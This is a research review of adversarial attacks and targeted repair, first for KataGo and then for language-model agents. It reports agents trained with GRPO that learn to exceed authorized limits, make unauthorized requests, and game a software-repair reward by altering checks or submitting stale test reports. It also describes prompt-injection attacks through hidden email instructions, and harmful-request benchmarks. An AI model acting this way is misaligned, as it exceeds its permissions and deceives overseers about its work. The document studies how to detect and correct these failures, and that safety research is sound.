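Training the attacker once more after the ninth repair broke the defense. The attacker then won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without using the intermediate KataGo versions. These won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. All three attackers used cyclic attacks. The repair had therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searched a lot, but had not removed the weakness.

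The repair also made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary play. In games at 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network beat the final repaired one 66% of the time, although both were still superhuman.

Most of the computation went into finding failures. KataGo's nine rounds of training took 282 GPU-days, while the attackers it practiced against, including the original one, took about 6,300, or about 22 times as much. Wu's method needed far fewer special games because he started them from positions in which the attack was already under way. However, it relied on an existing attacker and on someone who understood the attacker's games well enough to choose the positions.

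### Did KataGo learn the principle or the examples?

These results could mean that targeted practice fixed the failure the developers knew about and the new attackers found others. They could also mean that KataGo learned to handle the examples it had practiced without learning how cyclic groups work.

The similarity of the attacks supports the second reading. The new cyclic attackers change the size of the ring, its location or the stones inside it. A person who knows how to stop one of them can almost certainly stop the rest, but KataGo had to learn many of these variations separately. The last attacker from the nine-round experiment also won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without having trained against that network, so the two different repair efforts had left overlapping weaknesses.

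But the repairs carried over to some attacks that KataGo had not practiced against. The cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 network won only 5% of its games against the final network from the nine-round experiment, which had never played it. KataGo got steadily better at resisting this attacker over the first four rounds, then stopped improving. This comparison is close to a test on held-out failures, though all the attackers descend from the original one and may share some of its ways of playing.

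KataGo's internal activity also suggests that it learned something about cycles. Wang and colleagues compared this activity on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. A few parts of the network responded strongly to the difference. Training on cyclic positions changed their activity in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The comparison covers only a handful of positions.

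A new attacker's win rate can make a repair look less general than it is. The attacker needs only one type of position that KataGo misjudges and a reliable way to reach it. If a repair fixed 99% of cyclic positions, an attacker might still win most of its games by steering toward the remaining 1%. KataGo's error rate on a varied set of held-out cyclic positions would better measure how far the repair generalizes.

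The right measure depends on how failures arise in use. Anyone who expects deliberate attacks has to consider the worst remaining position. If dangerous situations arise by chance, a repair that covers most of them could prevent most accidents, even if an attacker could still find a gap.

### The missing run of ordinary self-play

None of these experiments continued ordinary self-play from the same network, for the same number of games, without the special positions. During the repair, KataGo's developers also introduced a new network design and, in March 2023, increased the amount of search in self-play. Either change might have helped against the old attacker.

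The timing of the improvements makes the special positions a more likely explanation. The cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 network beat every KataGo network of that design from March 2023 until February 2024, when Wu added positions from the attacker's games. The attacker's win rate then fell sharply. For almost a year before that, KataGo had trained on other cyclic positions and played millions of ordinary games without learning to stop this attack.

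Wang and colleagues also compared how much KataGo's internal activity changed before and after the repair began. Ordinary training added about 156 million examples from June to December 2022, and the next 142 million came after the repair began. On a cyclic position from a real game, the network's internal activity changed much more in the second period. This shows that the special games used in the repair had an unusually large effect for their number, but the researchers did not measure how often each network lost.

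KataGo's developers had also used this method on another weakness. Early versions played badly in a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, and adding positions from it to the training games eventually corrected the problem. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games now start from various unusual positions. Tseng and colleagues did not have these positions when they trained their transformer, and it lost a game to a professional who played the Flying Dagger. It won the next game, in which he agreed to avoid that opening.

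A direct test would take the last network before the repair, dated December 2022, and continue training two copies with the same design, amount of search and number of games. Only one copy would receive the cyclic positions. A third copy could start an equal share of games from other rare positions, as a counterpart to uniform restarts. Because the outcome of an attacker's training is hard to predict, the researchers would then train several new attackers against each copy, with equal budgets. In the nine-round experiment, three attackers made little progress, but the last one beat all the KataGo versions that had withstood them.

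Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training from December 2022 to May 2023 took about 2,800 GPU-days, so training each additional copy would take about as long. A control for the nine-round experiment would need 282 GPU-days of ordinary self-play to match only the computation used to train KataGo. Matching the attackers' training as well would take about 6,600 GPU-days, or 30% of the computation used to train the original network.

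Researchers could run a smaller version first. Tseng and colleagues' small network of KataGo's usual type took only 121 GPU-days to train from scratch and was already vulnerable to two cyclic attackers. Researchers could train ten such networks with cyclic positions and ten without, using less compute than one additional KataGo copy would need. These networks would be weaker than KataGo, but the comparison would not depend on a single run per group.

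## Continued training and targeted training in language-model agents

KataGo usually loses the game when it loses its ring of stones, so its reward discourages that failure. But language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, can earn more reward by breaking a rule when doing so lets them finish more of the rewarded work.

### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

Shen built tasks with this conflict and required each of them to meet two conditions. The agent must be able to reach the basic goal without breaking a rule, so the violation is avoidable. The best run that breaks a rule must also earn more than the best run that keeps them all:

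$$V_c^{*} = \max_{\text{compliant runs}} V \;<\; \max_{\text{violating runs}} V = V_s^{*}$$

where $V$ is a run's task reward, measured from a fixed baseline. To prove that a task meets both conditions, Shen carries out one run of each kind with the agent's own tools. The violating run has to earn more than a calculated upper limit for compliant runs. In one task, which involves releasing billing software, the best compliant run earns 0.87. A run with unauthorized requests and outdated test results earns 0.91, and both runs complete all the work.

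Subtracting a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from every run with a violation makes compliance the best strategy exactly when

$$\lambda > V_s^{*} - V_c^{*}.$$

In the billing task, the difference is at least 0.04. With a penalty of 0.03, the violating run would still have the higher reward, 0.88 to 0.87. Shen used a penalty of 1, which lowers that run's reward to −0.09. Exceeding the threshold ensures only that the highest-reward strategy is compliant, and training may still fail to find it. The penalty is also the same for one violation as for ten, so an agent that has already broken a rule has no further reason to avoid more violations in that run.

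The logistic model of a rare state shows what the threshold means for training. In that model, $L$ is the return an agent loses by failing. If a violation earns an extra $\Delta$ and costs a penalty of $\lambda$, then

$$L = \lambda - \Delta.$$

Without a penalty, $L$ is negative, and training makes the violation more likely. Restarts near the violation would only speed this up unless the penalty exceeds the threshold.

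### Violations that grew with training

Shen's agents start from Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, and learn with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes actions in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and actions in the other attempts less likely. If all attempts earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from that task.

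In the API task, the agent completes jobs by computing locally or by sending a limited number of requests to an outside service. In the Allocation task, it must distribute a resource over several periods without exceeding an authorized total. Each task also has an ordinary version whose limit is high enough that the agent doesn't need to violate it. Shen varied the share of conflict tasks in training, then tested the agents 48 times on each type of task. A violation counts as profitable if the run earns more than any compliant run could.

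| Training | Training tasks used | Profitable violations, API | Profitable violations, Allocation | API work with ample permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.5% | 20.8% | 0.834 |
| 25% conflict tasks, early | 64 | 18.8% | 25.0% | 0.999 |
| 100% conflict tasks, early | 64 | 81.3% | 37.5% | 0.983 |
| 25% conflict tasks, after 128 updates | 256 | 97.9% | 83.3% | 1.000 |

After 64 tasks, the agent trained with 25% conflict tasks looked almost as safe as the original model and was much better at its job. With more training on the same reward and task mixture, its profitable violations on the API task rose to 47 out of 48 attempts. A developer who tested the agent only after 64 tasks might have wrongly concluded that a few badly designed tasks do little harm. The work score with ample permission would not have alerted them to the coming rise in violations, as it was already near its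 maximum.

The logistic model predicts this delay. A lower share of conflict tasks reduces $r$, how often the agent meets the temptation. The agent therefore learns a profitable violation more slowly, but training still moves it toward the violation.

The final rates did not consistently rise or fall with the share of conflict tasks. Longer runs with about 50% and 100% conflict tasks both ended at 95.8% on the API task. On Allocation, they ended at 50% and 69%, respectively, both below the run with 25% conflict tasks. Because the runs differed in length and each mixture was run only once, they cannot establish how the share of conflict tasks affects the final rate.

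Shen also picked nine API tasks that the original model had completed without a violation in all 36 attempts. After training on the task reward, the model committed violations in 32 of 36 attempts. Some increase would be expected by chance because Shen chose tasks with no earlier violations, but not one this large.

Extended training produced real additional work in the API task, but it made the agent both less safe and less useful in a software-repair task called Validation. The reward there depends on a test report, which the agent can improve by altering the checks or submitting an old report. After training on this task, the agent broke the rules in all 48 attempts, compared with 1 of 48 before. Even with expanded permission, its score for actual repairs fell from 0.926 to 0.208.

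### A penalty at the start and a penalty later

Shen tested the penalty on the original model and on an agent that had already learned to break the rules. When training from the original model included the penalty, it prevented most violations on the API task:

| API task | Original model | Trained on task reward | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
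| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work with restricted permission | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work with expanded permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Under restricted permission, the agent with the penalty did less work than the agent without it, because the extra work of the agent without the penalty came largely from violations. In one pair of tests, the agent with the penalty made 9 requests under a small allowance and 17 under a larger one, and its work score rose from 0.708 to 1.000 without any violations. The penalty therefore did not simply make the agent less active overall.

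The comparison closest to repair started with one agent trained on the task reward. One copy continued training with the same reward, and the other continued with the penalty. Workshop is a version of Allocation with a different setting and different tool names.

| Task | Attempts with a violation, task reward only | Attempts with a violation, with penalty | Work with ample permission, task reward only | Work with ample permission, with penalty |
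|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 44 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Allocation | 43 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 0.661 | 0.767 |
| Workshop | 46 of 48 | 35 of 48 | 0.678 | 0.734 |

The penalty lowered the number of violations by about a quarter with almost no loss of useful work. Shen's graphs also show fewer profitable violations. The API agent still broke a rule in 71% of attempts, compared with 8% for the agent that had the penalty from the start. The two percentages come from different test sets, and the training lengths may have differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

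GRPO may explain part of it. If every attempt in a group contains a violation, each loses the same penalty, and the penalty disappears when the program subtracts the group's average. An agent that violates in 44 of 48 attempts would produce such a group about half the time, with eight independent attempts per task:

$$\left(\tfrac{44}{48}\right)^{8} \approx 0.50$$

In groups with no compliant attempt, training still favors the attempts with the most task reward, including those that gained it by violating. Such groups would be extremely rare for the original model, which had a violation rate of 27%. Developers who add a penalty late may therefore need examples of compliant runs, or easier tasks in which the agent sometimes complies.

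Unlike the comparisons of starting states, this experiment changes the objective by introducing a penalty. Under the original reward, the agent's violations did not count as failures, and more training made it better at what the developers had asked for. The experiment shows that changing the objective helps, but not whether practice near the violations would help further. Testing that would require giving both copies the penalty and only one of them extra practice on conflict tasks.

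The evidence is also limited because each copy was trained only once. The tests used 12 tasks with four attempts each, and Shen does not state that the copies received the same number of updates.

The rule-following carried over to some new kinds of task. Shen gave the agents trained on API and Allocation a release task in which the required tests and approvals change during the work. The agent trained with the penalty from the start finished 57 of 64 attempts without a violation, compared with 34 for the agent trained on task reward and 43 for the original model. When the permissions changed as well, the numbers were 36, 29 and 27. The agent trained with the penalty had therefore learned more than how to stay below one particular limit, but its advantage shrank as the rules became more complicated.

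### Reasoning errors that reinforcement learning left in place

Some errors persist through training even though they lower the reward. *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) studies such errors in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its experiments are relevant here because they track particular failures through training and then try to repair them, although a wrong answer to a school problem is not a safety violation.

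They looked for short phrases that predict a wrong answer. For each phrase $g$, they calculated

$$a(g) = \Pr[\text{the answer is correct} \mid \text{the attempt contains } g]$$

and kept the phrases with the lowest values. For OLMo2-1B, a small language model, on grade-school math problems, these included "there's a mistake" and "Let's recheck". Late in training, attempts with one of 66 such phrases were correct 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. Wang and Chen treat the phrases as signs that the model has reached a state from which it rarely recovers. They do not claim that the phrases cause the errors.

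Over 210 GRPO updates, the share of correct attempts rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share containing one of the failure phrases stayed between 5% and 7%. The model improved without entering these states less often.

That result is weaker evidence of persistent failure than it may seem. The success rate after the phrases rose at the same pace as overall accuracy, so training improved the model's behavior in these states. Some of the large overall gain came from learning to write answers in the required format, which the original model rarely did. Wang and Chen also chose the phrases from attempts at updates 120 to 140, so a phrase that training had eliminated by then could not appear on the list. The flat line therefore describes only the errors that survived, and readers cannot infer from it what share of all early errors did.

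Among questions where at least one of the model's five attempts contained a failure phrase, 46% had another attempt with the correct answer. GRPO can train the model on the contrast between the two attempts, but if few attempts recover after "Let's recheck", training provides few examples of how to recover.

### A repair through retrieved text

Wang and Chen tried to supply the missing examples before reinforcement learning. They searched a large collection of training text for exact matches of the failure phrases and extracted about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) around each match. They trained the base model to predict the next token on 35 million tokens of this text, then repeated the reinforcement learning with the same settings.

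In this approach, developers use the first trained agent only to find the failures. They then change the model it started from and train a new agent, rather than applying targeted repair to the finished one.

The matched control used the same steps and the same amount of text, but the program found that text by searching for neutral phrases such as "step 1", which isolates the benefit of choosing text by failure phrases. The targeted text gave higher final accuracy than the control in 10 of 11 settings, each a combination of model, task and insertion point in the math and mixed-question experiments. One of the 10 used 100 million tokens instead of 35 million. If both kinds of text were equally good and the settings were independent, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. However, the settings are not independent because they share models and texts, and most had only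 one run per method.

The researchers repeated one of the math experiments three times, with the text inserted before mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. These are the final accuracies in percent:

| Added text | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| Neutral phrases | 35.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 | 36.2 |
| Failure phrases | 39.2 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

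The targeted text beat the neutral text by 2.0 points on average, but 1.2 of those points arose because the neutral text made performance worse. Compared with no added text, the gain was 0.8 points, which Wang and Chen consider within the noise. A matched control can therefore make a repair look useful even when developers would have done better to leave the model alone. In one experiment with mixed questions, the targeted text beat the neutral text by 2.0 points but left accuracy 1.1 points lower than with no added text.

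The gain also does not clearly come from the states that Wang and Chen had diagnosed. In the first of the three runs, the targeted text nearly doubled the share of attempts with a failure phrase, from 5.7% to 10.6%. The success rate after these phrases rose from 25.7% to 29.2%, but it rose almost as much with neutral text, to 28.7%. Individual reflection phrases such as "Let's recheck" still led to a correct answer only about 5–12% of the time. The main change was that the model wrote the phrases more often. Wang and Chen therefore conclude that the repaired states alone cannot account for the higher accuracy.

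The results for missing skills were mixed. For Qwen3-4B, attempts containing "the inverse of A" went from 0% to 50% correct, and attempts containing "Then, the derivative of" went from 0% to 62%. But the model's success rate after the full set of phrases used to build one of its own text collections fell slightly, from 41% to 37%.

Training on more targeted text could seriously reduce performance. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 37.5% to 40.5% with 35 million tokens of targeted text, but fell to 18.8% when a billion tokens were used instead.

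### The longer run that is missing

None of Wang and Chen's comparison groups only continued reinforcement learning. Their procedure needs one complete run to find the failures and another after the repair. For developers starting from scratch, the control would therefore continue the first run for another 210 updates, plus enough further training to match the compute used for the added text. Such a run might have reached 38.2% without any repair.

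In another experiment, Wang and Chen gave models 32 attempts at each of 500 math problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The base model solved 91.2% of the problems, and 90.6% after reinforcement learning. Training had made single attempts much more likely to be correct, but it had not increased the number of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. If longer training continued in this way, it would help with errors the model sometimes avoids and do little for problems it never solves. The model with targeted text solved 92.2%, but these differences amount to only a few problems.

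Wang and Chen cite a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues as evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can achieve more than ordinary runs. They argue that the base model's skills still set a limit, since reinforcement learning can combine only skills the model already has. A few hundred updates are too few to show where that limit lies, just as Chen and Xie's shorter card-game runs did not show what longer ones would gain.

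### Training on corrected versions of failed runs

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) includes a control with longer training. Its method, FATE, addresses two kinds of safety failure. In the AgentDojo tests, an email or another document contains hidden instructions meant to divert the agent from the user's task. In the AgentHarm tests, users ask for harmful actions that the agent should refuse.

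FATE first runs the current agent on a set of development tasks. Verifiers, mostly programs that inspect the result, score each run for security, usefulness, unnecessary refusal and valid tool use. For every failure, FATE shows the agent the original task, the failed run and the scores, and asks for eight corrected runs. It then resets the environment, carries out each correction and scores it again.

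For example, a user asks the agent to find a travel coordinator's email and add the flight's arrival time to a note. The email ends with an instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so. A good correction adds the arrival time and ignores the instruction. Refusing the whole task would also be secure, but FATE rejects that correction because it does not help the user.

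To select corrections, FATE first removes those that fall below minimum scores for usefulness, refusal and tool use. It then removes any correction for which another is at least as good on all four scores and better on one, and gives priority to the remaining corrections that have no serious weakness in any score. The agent learns to imitate the chosen corrections, and a form of GRPO then trains it further on new corrections. The whole process runs twice, so the second round works on the failures of the improved agent.

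During training, the agent sees its failed run and the feedback before it writes a correction. In use, it has to avoid the failure without that help, so the lesson must carry over to ordinary prompts. The tests used tasks that had played no part in the repair. For Qwen3-8B-Instruct, Yin and colleagues report these results:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out |
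|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Longer training with equal compute | 78.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Imitating the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Imitating corrections without checking them | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Choosing corrections for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Corrections from a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

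FATE lowered the success rate of attacks by 27.2 percentage points, while longer training with the same compute lowered it by 3.1. FATE also raised the agent's success rate on harmless tasks from 74.2% to 83.6% and made unnecessary refusals slightly less common, so the agent did not become safer by refusing everything.

Yin and colleagues describe the control as additional training steps for the original model, without the search for failures or the selected corrections. They do not specify its data or reward, so it is unclear how much its poor result shows about extended training. If its training contained no feedback about attacks or harmful requests, the model had little opportunity to learn to handle them. The result would then show that safety feedback is valuable in general, but not whether that feedback has to come from the agent's own failures.

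In the other controls, unchecked corrections alone account for about 70% of the drop in successful attacks and 74% of the drop in harmful actions. The checks and the balanced selection contribute the rest, and they matter most for usefulness. When corrections were chosen for security alone, the agent resisted almost as many attacks but completed far fewer of the users' tasks.

None of these groups was trained to imitate successful runs from randomly chosen tasks, with the same verifiers and the same number of examples. A comparison with such a group would separate the benefit of good examples from the benefit of knowing where the agent fails.

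The repair was also incomplete, because attacks still succeeded more than half the time. The paper's summary reports reductions of 33.5% in successful attacks and 82.6% in harmful actions compared with strong baselines, but these figures match the improvement over the original model. The best existing defense in the comparison, a filter on the agent's tools, reduced the attack success rate to 55.2%. FATE's rate was only 1.2 percentage points lower, although its agent completed more of the users' tasks.

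Checking the corrections takes a large share of the compute. Cutting verifier calls to a quarter raised the attack success rate from 54.0% to 62.1%, the same as with no filtering. Doubling the original number of calls lowered the rate only from 54.0% to 53.2%.

### Finding the step at which a run was lost

Restarting training episodes shortly before a failure requires finding the step where the run went wrong, which can be very hard for a language-model agent. FATE avoids this requirement by correcting the run from the beginning.

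Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how hard. (Their first author is a different researcher from the author of *Shortcuts and Boundaries*.) They studied two agents that fix bugs in real software projects, and did not train either of them further. They define the value of a partial run as

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{the first } t \text{ steps, with the remaining step budget}].$$

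The agent's chance of success after step $t$ is estimated by rebuilding the exact state of the software at that point, letting the agent continue many times with different random choices, and counting the successes. A large drop between two consecutive steps shows where the run went wrong. In one run, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded when started just before a file search, and none of 32 succeeded when started just after it. The search had led the agent to the wrong part of the program.

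This value describes one agent, so a low value does not make a state "bad" in Tappler and colleagues' sense. A better agent might still succeed from there. Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the first step from which this agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence.

Asking another language model to read the run and point out the first mistake would take much less computation. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave 188 answers about 47 failed runs of the main agent. Only seven answers identified the step with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. In 66% of the answers that named a step, the chance of success did not fall at that step. The two newest models also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A human reviewer with software experience labeled some of the same runs, and the chance of success did not drop at five of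 the ten labeled steps that the researchers tested.

The models often marked the moment when an error became visible in the code, but the agent had usually gone wrong earlier, while it was still reading. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run, which in a 60-step run is about step 17, more than 40 steps before the end. Going back ten steps from the end, as König and colleagues do in CartPole, would therefore usually be far too late for these agents.

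In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances fell over several decisions, and no single step accounted for half of the total loss. Measuring more carefully helps only to a degree. A full measurement used an average of 331 continuations per failed run, including about 55 to test the models' answers. In simulated repetitions without those tests, the procedure identified the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

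The measurements still helped with a simpler decision: when a program should abandon a run and restart the task with the steps that remain. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the best measured point would raise the average success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step named by a language model would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the program would also abandon runs that were about to succeed. In 240 actual restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% if it had continued.

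These fresh starts happen while the agent is in use, and they leave the agent unchanged. For training, the best place to begin depends on how often the agent succeeds from there. GRPO learns from a group only if its rewards differ. When each of eight attempts succeeds with probability $V$, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is

$$1 - V^{8} - (1-V)^{8}.$$

This is 99% for $V = 0.5$, 57% for $V = 0.1$ and 15% for $V = 0.02$. A training program therefore needs only a step from which the agent sometimes succeeds, not the exact step at which a run was lost. A rough estimate of $V$ at a few points may be enough to find such a step. In a simulation by Shen and colleagues, a search that began with fewer points was as accurate as the full procedure, though it still took 230 continuations.

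Even a rough search can require many attempts relative to training. Shen's 128-update run used 2,048 attempts, about as many as six of the full measurements that Shen and colleagues made. The continuations are shorter than complete runs, and developers could also train on them, which would offset part of the added computation. Restart states can also be hard to reconstruct. When the researchers replayed the recorded commands, they reproduced the original results in only 74% of the main agent's runs that they tried, because some programs print different values each time. Developers would have to exclude the other failures from such a repair, or loosen the check and accept restart states that differ from the originals.
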